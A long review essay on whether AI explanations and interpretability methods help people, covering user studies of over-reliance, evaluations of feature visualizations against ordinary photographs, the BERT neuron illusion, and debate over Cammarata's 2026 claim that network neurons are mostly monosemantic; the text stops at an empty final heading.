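*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people in total and hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, which predicts price from a weighted sum of an apartment's features. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the square footage, and another used eight. Some participants could see the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only the prediction. For ordinary apartments, every group saw the same predictions, so any difference in behavior had to come from the presentation.

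In the first experiment, each participant guessed what the model would predict, then saw the real prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, u₁ the participant's guess at it, and u₂ the participant's own estimate of the price, the two main measures are

simulation error = |m − u₁|, deviation = |m − u₂|

A small simulation error means that the person understands what the model will do. A small deviation means that the person follows its advice.

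People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at predicting its output. But in their own decisions, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to follow the model, because it was more accurate than they were.

The results were worse for the unusual apartments. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's prediction was far too high because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights, and therefore where the extra money came from, stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to the US median.

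The other two experiments tested why seeing the weights did harm. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the harm disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms essentially removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people were so occupied with the numbers that they didn't notice the apartment was unusual.

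The weights of a linear regression are its entire computation, so these participants had a perfectly faithful explanation, and it still made them worse at catching an error. This counts against a popular explanation of XAI's troubles, which is that a saliency map may mislead people because it isn't faithful to the network, and that a more faithful method should fix the problem. The amount of information also mattered. In an analysis that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned in advance, the people who saw all eight weights, far fewer than a neural network has, did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices.

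The experiments have limits. The participants were laypeople doing a short online task, and the evidence about errors comes from only two unusual apartments in each experiment, some of them invented. The remedies were also simple. If asking people for their own estimate first is enough to undo the damage, the problem was partly how the experimenters presented the model, and better presentation can fix it.

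Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested post-hoc explanations more directly. They asked people to predict a model's behavior on new text and tabular inputs, and compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict models of tabular data, and explanations that refer to typical examples helped people predict how a model would respond to a changed input. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. So a finding that users like explanations, such as the one in Turek's briefing, doesn't show that the explanations work.

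### How over-reliance cancels a benefit

Following a wrong prediction too closely is called over-reliance. Invented numbers show how it can hide a real improvement. Suppose an adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, and whenever the user rejects wrong advice, the other answer is correct. The user's score is

0.90 × 80 + 0.50 × 20 = 72 + 10 = 82

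This beats the adviser by two. Now the adviser starts to explain itself. The explanations are persuasive, so the user accepts 95% of the right advice but also 70% of the wrong advice:

0.95 × 80 + 0.30 × 20 = 76 + 6 = 82

The explanations raise the user's score by four points on the questions where the adviser was right and lower it by four on those where it was wrong. These effects cancel out, so they don't appear in the total score.

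More generally, if p is the share of questions the adviser gets right, explanations raise the score only when

p × (rise in acceptance of right advice) > (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

The same explanations can therefore look good or bad depending on how often the adviser is right. In the table, only this rate changes, and the user behaves as in the example.

| Adviser right, out of 100 | User without explanations | User with explanations |
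|---|---|---|
| 60 | 74 | 69 |
| 80 | 82 | 82 |
| 90 | 86 | 88.5 |

With the best adviser, explanations raised the user's score only because they made the user accept more advice. They didn't make the user any better at telling good advice from bad, and the user would have scored 90 by accepting everything. A real user would probably also adjust to a better or worse adviser, which the table leaves out.

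*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) collected studies that had reported better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. In nearly all of them, the AI alone would have done better still. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In another, people judging nutrition were right 46% of the time alone and 74% with help, against 75% for the AI. These gains matter when the law requires a person to make the final decision. However, the studies compared people who had help with people who had none, so some of the gain comes from the AI's recommendation rather than its explanation, and the results don't show that anyone learned when to distrust the AI.

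Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people on three tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. In two tasks, people decided whether each of 50 reviews, of beers or of books, was positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of highlighted words or phrases, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. Participants earned a bonus for high accuracy, and on the reviews, copying the AI was not enough to earn it.

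On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw the words that LIME picked out for the AI's answer reached 88%, which isn't a significant difference. Results on the other tasks were similar, and explanations written by a human didn't improve accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence alone.

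The results behind these flat totals were much like the invented example. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes about books were obvious to most people, who then learned to take its advice less seriously.

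The evidence about wrong advice again comes from few examples. The AI was wrong about eight reviews in each set and seven law questions, and everyone doing a task saw the same ones. Different reviews could have changed the size of the effect, and perhaps its direction.

A more serious limitation is that the human-written explanations had little to do with the model. For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones, and participants read the argument for whichever answer the AI had recommended. This showed that a good argument for a wrong answer persuades people, but it didn't test whether an accurate account of why the model chose that answer would have warned them. The LIME highlights come closer to testing this, though they are only approximate.

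The comparison with confidence is the most useful result for anyone choosing what to build. Confidence is an easy baseline to provide, although Bansal and colleagues had to correct the reviews model's scores before they matched how often it was right. An explanation that doesn't improve decisions beyond what a confidence score achieves isn't worth much as decision support. Participants had a more favorable impression of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the human-chosen phrases, plus the case for the other answer when the AI was unsure, said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

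Turek may still be right about some systems. The DARPA projects he describes include tools for examining a model rather than for taking its advice, and a person looking for errors may use an explanation differently from one who wants to finish 50 reviews. His point about difficulty is less useful for explaining the results on the law questions. Those questions were hard for the participants, who got about two-thirds right without help, but explanations still helped no more than showing them the model's confidence.

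### What researchers publish and what practitioners say

User studies were still uncommon in the field in 2023 and 2024. The 2026 paper *Position* examined 617 papers from the three main machine-learning conferences in those years. It found that 11% included a user study, while 77% proposed a new method. It also found that 56% claimed to have tested faithfulness and 76% demonstrated or discussed a practical use.

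Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, read the papers and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). That is good enough for the 77% figure but leaves real doubt about the 11% figure, because the 12% error rate in the check was about as large. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where the researchers acknowledge that user studies are more common, so it fairly describes machine-learning research but not XAI as a whole.

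The count is also relevant to whether XAI and mechanistic interpretability are separate. The most common topic was explanation by concepts, which includes sparse autoencoders, with 31% of the papers. Mechanistic interpretability had 19%, and saliency maps and other feature attribution had 18%. The categories overlap, but saliency researchers clearly weren't the only ones who ran few user studies.

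*Position* also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly and 32.4% said moderately, a total of 26 people. Respondents mentioned uses such as understanding data and debugging models. These answers are more favorable than the skeptical argument would suggest, and they fit poorly with the paper's own opening claim that explanations rarely influence real work.

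There are reasons to discount these answers. The paper warns that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. It also cites 2020 research by Kaur and colleagues, in which practitioners were sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused. Among the survey's respondents, 44.1% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Nearly a quarter had not evaluated faithfulness, or had assumed it, and only four people had run a user study. When choosing a method, 52.9% went by how easy it was to implement and 29.4% by whether rigorous research supported it.

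*Position* cites Bhatt and colleagues (2020), among others, for the view that post-hoc tools have had little effect on the people they might serve, including model developers, domain experts and decision-makers. In its survey, 13 of the 34 respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their work, and 15 had trouble explaining the results to end users. The paper also gives the example of a saliency map that correctly marks a lesion in a mammogram. If the radiologist has already seen the lesion, the map doesn't help with the diagnosis or with deciding what to do next.

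The claim that people gained little from XAI is too broad. It is well supported for decisions made with an AI's advice, at least in studies that compared explanations with a simple alternative. For developers who debug their own models, the evidence suggests that explanations did help, but it is weak and consists mostly of the developers' own testimony.

### When the users are researchers

Most of these experiments tested people who had no particular interest in the model. A participant in the beer study spent about 17 seconds on each review. A researcher may study one circuit for months, and can use software to check details that nobody could keep in mind. Information overload among the participants is therefore weak evidence that researchers would be overloaded too. *Position* allows for this difference. It criticizes methods that are claimed to be useful to particular people, and exempts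 research that studies a model's internals mainly for scientific understanding.

The exemption is reasonable, but it doesn't cover Amodei's "MRI for AI", which would produce a result that someone reads before deciding whether to release a model. That person is taking advice, as the participants in these experiments were, and could be too easily reassured by a clear account of how the model works. In the invented example, all mistakes also count equally, whereas approving a dangerous model could be far worse than delaying a safe one. If an explanation makes people more likely to accept both good and bad verdicts, it could do more harm than good here even if it raises the share of correct decisions.

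Showing people a system's real mechanism won't necessarily solve this. Gunning and Aha recall that early AI systems could print a trace of their logical steps, so their explanations were exact. Those explanations still fell short, because users often need more than a summary of a system's inner workings. The apartment experiments suggest the same. Both cases involve systems far simpler than a language model, and neither involved specialists whose job was to understand the system, so they show only that an accurate account of the mechanism isn't enough by itself.

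Explanations need to be tested even when the people using them have technical training. Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists, and Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations don't track how useful the explanations are. Anyone who judges an explanation by how much it seems to clarify could therefore be misled, including a researcher who looks at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and feels that the neuron now makes sense.

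Mechanistic interpretability's users are researchers, so predicting the model is a fairer test of it than helping a layperson judge beer reviews. *ALMANACS* (2023) uses prediction to benchmark explanations of language models. An explanation method annotates a record of the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, and a separate predictor uses the annotated record to guess how the model will answer new ones. The new questions differ systematically from the old ones so that the predictor can't succeed just by finding a similar question in the record.

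*ALMANACS* also identifies a problem with this kind of test. If a model usually answers correctly, an explanation that only argues for the correct answer will help people predict the model, even if its writer knew nothing about the model's internals. The human-written arguments in the law experiment were explanations of this kind. A test of mechanistic explanations should therefore include questions that the model gets wrong, where knowing the right answer doesn't help, and should compare the explanations with the record alone.

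In some experiments closer to mechanistic work, people used feature visualizations to predict what activates a neuron, or searched a model for a planted flaw. The experimenters knew the right answers beforehand, so they could count how often people found them.

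## Feature visualizations compared with ordinary photographs

Feature visualization is part of the history of both explainable AI (XAI) and mechanistic interpretability. Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009, and XAI researchers still class it as a post-hoc explanation. Chris Olah did much to refine it, and his team relied on it to find the curve circuit. If XAI's loose evaluation habits carried over into mechanistic interpretability, feature visualization is a likely place to find them.

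### Climbing the gradient

A saliency map starts from an existing image. Feature visualization starts from a neuron and makes an image for it:

1. Fill an image x with random noise.
2. Run the network and record the neuron's activation, a(x).
3. Use backpropagation to find the gradient of the activation, ∂a/∂x.
4. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x, where η is a small step size.
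5. Repeat from step 2, often thousands of times.

The weights stay fixed while the image changes. Suppose an image has two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the neuron computes a = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). The gradient is (2, −1). A step with η = 0.1 changes the gray image (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.4) and raises the activation from 0.5 to 1. Gradient ascent ends at (1, 0), a white pixel beside a black one, where the activation is 2.

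In a real network, this procedure produces an image full of fine, meaningless noise that nevertheless excites the neuron strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, compare it to an optical illusion for networks. To get something legible, researchers add regularization, which rewards images for looking more natural. One way to do this is to subtract a penalty R, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses:

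maximize a(x) − λR(x)

In the two-pixel example, the penalty could be the squared difference between neighboring pixels, (x₁ − x₂)². With λ = 1, the best image becomes (1, 0.5), and the black pixel turns gray. The neuron hasn't changed, so the gray comes entirely from the penalty.

Some methods blur the image at every step instead. Others shift, rotate or rescale it slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. The most realistic pictures come from combining the neuron with a second network that has learned what photographs look like, but it may be unclear which network a detail came from.

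This resembles Guided Backpropagation, where the step that made the map attractive also made it less informative. An important difference is that anyone can feed the finished picture back into the network and confirm that the neuron responds strongly to it. It is still unclear what people can learn from this about how the neuron responds to other inputs.

### Why not just look at photographs?

An obvious baseline is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and look at those that activate the neuron most. Olah and colleagues argued that optimization adds to this by separating what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in photographs with the rest of the dog's face, so photographs may not show whether an eye alone would activate a neuron. A synthetic image could show an eye by itself. Google Research's *Feature Visualization*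 (2017), a blog post announcing their article, went further and claimed that the team could visualize what every neuron in the image classifier GoogLeNet detects.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared feature visualizations with ordinary photographs in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, the network in the curve study. Each trial tested one unit, a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image. Participants saw two new photographs, one that activated the unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strong one with the help of reference images for the unit, which were either synthetic or real photographs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

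| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong image, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

People in the first experiment scored close to chance without reference images, so the synthetic images did carry information about the network, but the photographs carried more. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts on these networks did no better than laypeople. Participants scored only slightly higher on units that Olah's team had singled out as easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference wasn't significant, so selective publication doesn't explain the result.

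The samples were small, but the second experiment replicated the first, and the team later got the same main result with crowdworkers. A stronger objection is that the test images were also photographs, which gives photographs an advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on natural images. That's fair, but it doesn't address the argument about causes. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, a participant who thinks it responds to whole dogs will still usually pick the right photograph.

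### Covering part of the image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the argument about causes in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, one with a square patch placed where it reduced the activation most and the other with the patch where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit strongly. For example, someone who knows that a unit's activation depends on an animal's eyes should be able to tell that covering the eyes reduces it more than covering the tail.

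The study involved 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers themselves, who served as experts. Each crowdworker saw one type of reference image:

| Reference images | Crowdworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, mixed, or blurred photographs | 66–67% |

The blurred photographs left only the most important patch sharp. The mixed set had five photographs and four synthetic images.

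People scored above 50% without references because covering the main object in a photograph usually matters more than covering the background. A rule of always keeping the main object visible scored 63%. Synthetic images added about 7 percentage points out of a possible 40, and every other type of reference added about the same. The two experts did only slightly better than the crowdworkers.

The synthetic images had no measurable advantage over photographs at the task that was supposed to justify them. However, the square patch of fixed size used in the experiment is crude and may cover the eyes and half the face together. With margins of error of 3 to 5 points, the experiment could also have missed a small advantage. But the burden of proof is on those who recommend synthetic images, because strongly activating photographs are easy to find and require no regularization.

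As far as Borowski and colleagues could find, researchers spent about a decade making feature visualizations clearer before anyone measured whether they helped people predict what units inside a network do. This delay looks similar to the one in XAI. The failure is milder than that of Guided Backpropagation, however, because people do learn about trained units from feature visualizations, though no more than they learn from ordinary photographs.

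### Larger and newer models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether the difficulty disappears as networks improve. A larger network could have enough units to give each feature its own, and a network that makes more humanlike decisions might use more humanlike features. They repeated the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine models, which ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a model with 89 million. Some of the models had trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

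None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the latest designs were slightly harder. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every model, including a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. Many had expected this network to yield better visualizations, and it did, but photographs remained far more helpful.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the models. They replaced the photograph that activated a unit most with one at the 99th percentile, which still activates the unit more than almost all the others. Scores with synthetic images fell close to chance, and scores with photographs, the better method, also fell sharply. With either method, participants had learned how a unit behaves at its extreme but little about the rest of its range.

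Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give people almost no information about what the unit responds to. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one of the 2023 models and 53.6% for another, because they could still rule out the wrong answer by comparing it with the weakly activating references. The order of those two models reverses when each model's original score is measured relative to its score with the mid-ranked photographs.

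This weakens the 2023 ranking of models, especially since the differences were already small. It weakens the comparison between photographs and synthetic images less, because in the 2020 experiment photographs also did better when participants saw a single strong example and had no weak ones to help them rule out answers.

### Pictures unrelated to normal behavior

All these experiments used unaltered networks. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations show any image, including the Mona Lisa, while the units respond to photographs as before. In one altered network, accuracy on photographs fell by only 0.4 percentage points. In another it didn't change, although all 512 units in one layer had nearly the same visualization.

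An auditor who didn't train the model therefore can't rely on these pictures to show what it does. LIME and SHAP have the same weakness, and here too the result doesn't show how often the method misleads when nobody is trying to deceive. Photographs aren't a safe alternative, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate them as well.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. If a synthetic "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. The researchers scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored about 0, which means the network processed a synthetic cat and a photographed cat about as differently as photographs of two different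 classes. Similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference is expected in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures that the synthetic images don't imitate well. The difference is harder to dismiss in the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units for parts of objects. The check covered only visualizations of the final layer, where each unit stands for a known class, so it doesn't directly show how inaccurate pictures of intermediate units are.

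There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble. A perfect visualization gives the input where a function f is highest and perhaps the one where it is lowest. Someone who ignores the pictures and always guesses the midpoint of the range will be wrong by at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, or even a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Participants scored 82%, so trained units aren't the worst case, but scores were high only near the extremes of the activation range.

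### Using both together

Defenders can fairly say that nobody sensible proposed using feature visualizations alone. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself, and they listed advantages of photographs, such as showing what moderately activates a neuron. They also noted that some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

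One of their examples shows how synthetic images and photographs can work together. The synthetic image for one neuron looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they used the optimizer to generate several different images, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur. They checked this against photographs and found it broadly right. The neuron even responded to a spoon with a color and texture like dog fur.

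The mixed condition in the occlusion experiment comes closest to testing this reply, and it showed no benefit. But it's an imperfect test, because the synthetic images replaced some of the photographs instead of adding to them, and participants, unlike researchers, couldn't form a guess and then look for evidence. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualizations for exploration, but not for confirming a hypothesis, and advise combining them with other methods. The curve study roughly followed this approach, since its evidence came from further tests and not from the visualizations. It hasn't been shown that the researchers would have missed the curve detectors with photographs alone.

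Synthetic images are clearly useful when the aim is to produce a response rather than to describe one. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) applied the technique to models of the human visual system and validated the images on people in a brain scanner. But an image that produces a strong response needn't be typical of the images that normally produce one. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) optimized images for a face-selective region in a model of the brain. The region's predicted response to these images was about four times its predicted response to a photograph of a face, and Bladon and Bent regard them as exaggerated stimuli, not as typical examples.

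The AI Frontiers essay says that no interpretability finding of this kind has stood the test of time, which is too harsh for a technique that researchers still use and improve. It is less clear whether the improvements help people understand networks. Colin and colleagues showed participants a newer kind of synthetic image, nine photographs, and heatmaps marking where the feature was active, then asked them to click where they expected the feature in a new photograph. Participants did well, with typical scores from 71 to 86 for six models, on a scale where 50 is chance. But everyone saw all three aids, so the scores don't show how much the synthetic image contributed. Participants' own impressions wouldn't settle this either, because when they described features in words in a companion task, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, the model whose features they were worst at locating.

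## Neurons named after their strongest examples

In the experiments on feature visualization, people learned at least as much about a unit from ordinary photographs as from synthetic images. A researcher might therefore skip the synthetic images and name neurons from real inputs, as many do. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large dataset and record the neuron's activation for every input.
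2. Sort the inputs by activation and keep the strongest, often about ten.
3. Look for something they have in common.
4. Name the neuron after it.

Naming a neuron after its strongest examples needs no optimizer and works for text as well as images. But ten sentences are only 0.006% of the 164,246 in one dataset discussed below, and a name based on them may not fit the rest of what the neuron does.

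### The arithmetic of cherry-picking

Researchers select again when they choose which neurons to show. Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons, and 1% of them look clean only because their strongest examples happen to share an obvious theme. An author then has 100 striking figures to choose from, and a paper needs perhaps six. In a second network, where 90% of the neurons really are clean, the author would have 9,000. Six hand-picked figures would look equally good in either case, so readers can't tell from them which network the author studied.

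Six random neurons would be much more informative. In the first network, the chance that all six look clean is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. In the second it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The printed figure could look the same whether or not the neurons were picked at random, so a reader needs to know how the author chose them.

### A BERT neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how the choice of dataset can mislead even a careful researcher. BERT is a Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each number in the final layer's list as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through it from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For neuron 221, they describe the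 strongest examples from three of these:

| Collection | What the strongest sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Quora questions | They ask what a song means |
| Question-answering passages | They report historical events and open with a date |
| Novels | A character takes something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

Someone who had only the Quora questions would have found a convincing song neuron.

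To see whether this was typical, they showed people sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Some sets contained a neuron's strongest sentences and some contained random ones. Others contained the strongest sentences for a random direction, which is a random weighted mix of all 768 numbers. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were random. Two people judged each set:

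| Ten sentences | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Patterns were far more common among strong examples than among random sentences, so they weren't all imaginary. But random directions had as many patterns as neurons did, so a pattern was no evidence that the neuron was a special unit of meaning. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The 14% rate for random sentences suggests that an accident rate of 1% may be too low. At 14%, a network of 10,000 neurons would produce 1,400 accidental figures.

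Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activations, so the most extreme sentences in any direction differ from one collection to the next. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the extreme sentences are often neighbors and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. Similarly, many people fish in Norway's northernmost towns and most people speak German in Italy's, but neither trait is what "north" means. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported an average of 1.6 patterns per direction, and another reported 0.56.

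BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning. In about a quarter of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose within one collection, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections, still far more than chance would produce. Strong examples are a poor way to find these directions because each sentence has many properties besides the one that matters.

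The "neurons" in this experiment were entries in the list of numbers that a layer passes on, which limits how far the result applies to the later dispute. Most other studies look at units inside a layer, where the network applies the function f to each unit separately. That is some reason to expect a single unit to mean more than a random mix, so these units might do better than BERT's output did. Testing this would require repeating the experiment on units inside a layer, with a second dataset and random directions as controls.

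### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known neuron in this debate is in InceptionV1, the network with the curve circuit. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, made it famous, though Olah and colleagues had mentioned mixtures of cats and cars in 2017. Astral Codex Ten's post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes a description of the neuron as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". It also fires for fox faces. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it appears to have several unrelated meanings.

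The leading explanation was superposition. A network with 1,000 neurons can represent more than 1,000 concepts if it spreads each concept over several neurons and reuses the same neurons for unrelated concepts that rarely occur together. On this view, researchers should extract features with a sparse autoencoder and name those instead of neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network. It reports that they split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts and uncovered curve detectors that nobody had seen among the single neurons.

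In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher then at MIT, criticized figures of this kind as cherry-picked. The arithmetic supports his worry, which applies equally to messy neurons, because an author who wants to show that networks are tangled can also choose from thousands of neurons. Cammarata has since admitted to something close to this. *Zoom In* introduced superposition with a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and he now writes that it was "the only one I ever saw".

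In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on October 15, 2026, Cammarata reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes, which appear in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Some of the evidence goes beyond the original images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a Doberman's face or a snail's shell. The Doberman is a useful test because a neuron that detected animal faces should fire for it. According to other reports, the neuron also fires for V-shaped flames and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes lower its activation.

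However, Cammarata found the V in about five seconds by looking at images he had seen hundreds of times, the same procedure that would have produced the song neuron. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their shared feature. This makes it less clear how much the V explains by itself. The curve team's method could help test this by showing the network plain Vs, with no animal or vehicle, and checking whether they activate the neuron as strongly as a cat's face does. The cat legs also need an explanation.

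### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata claims that most apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out during training from one pattern into related ones. In his example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly without untangling the network first.

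His work on InceptionV1 tests this against superposition. He retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Superposition should make a small network combine unrelated things in the same neuron. He reports that the small network's neurons instead covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. These are still his own judgments, but anyone can browse the network online, which answers the charge of cherry-picking better than selected figures would.

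The essay's most quoted figures are about language models:

| Model | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 1.7% | Neurons judged interpretable by the project's "most generous measure" |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | about 70% | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | about 90% | Neuron poles with one main job |

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent language models, a neuron inside a layer computes

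a = SiLU(g) · u

where g and u are two weighted sums of the neuron's inputs and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. Because u can be negative, a can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The neuron then adds a × w to the model's running state, where w is a fixed list of numbers, so a negative activation pushes the model the opposite way. Cammarata counts the two signs separately. This is a sensible way to study such neurons, but it changes the percentage. If every neuron in a model fired positively for cats and negatively for tax law, 100% of the poles would have one job and none of the neurons would. Even without such cases, if 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles are clean in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons.

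The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore compares different models and different units. The two GPT-2 XL figures come from the same model but are based on different standards. In the 2023 project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, a language model described each neuron, and the researchers scored the description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. That is a different requirement from having one main meaning. Sampling error for 500 random neurons is only about 4 percentage points either way, so it isn't the problem. Better tools may also account for part of the increase, which would support Cammarata's argument.

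Cammarata acknowledges much of this, calling the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen3-32B audit preliminary. The audit found that another 7% or so of poles had two related functions and that 2–4% remained unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations are included. In small samples where he looked more closely at strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

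He also works for Goodfire, an interpretability startup that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and its business benefits from a finding that neural networks are easy to read. On the other hand, he is contradicting work that made his reputation.

### Reactions to the essay

Some of the strongest praise came from OpenAI staff. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, records Dean Ball's suggestion that the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. It also quotes an employee who posts as roon, who said people may remember it as "a major moment in scientific history". Another commenter, Evžen Wybitul, observed that the most excited people at OpenAI didn't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers mostly thought the essay was fine.

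Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, responded with a parable and did not accept the conclusions, although thezvi thinks he has become slightly less pessimistic. Potts, who defends interpretability research in general, called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

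Nanda's complaint about definitions seems the most important. With enough freedom to decide what counts as related, a person can find a theme in almost any ten examples, as the BERT annotators sometimes did with random ones. But some of Cammarata's examples are hard to explain this way. He found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses full of apparently random characters. The characters were in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, and when he decoded them, he got "pr" words. The link between "iy" and "do it yourself" is looser, and a rule fixed in advance for which branches count as related would help.

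### The technical paper and independent checks

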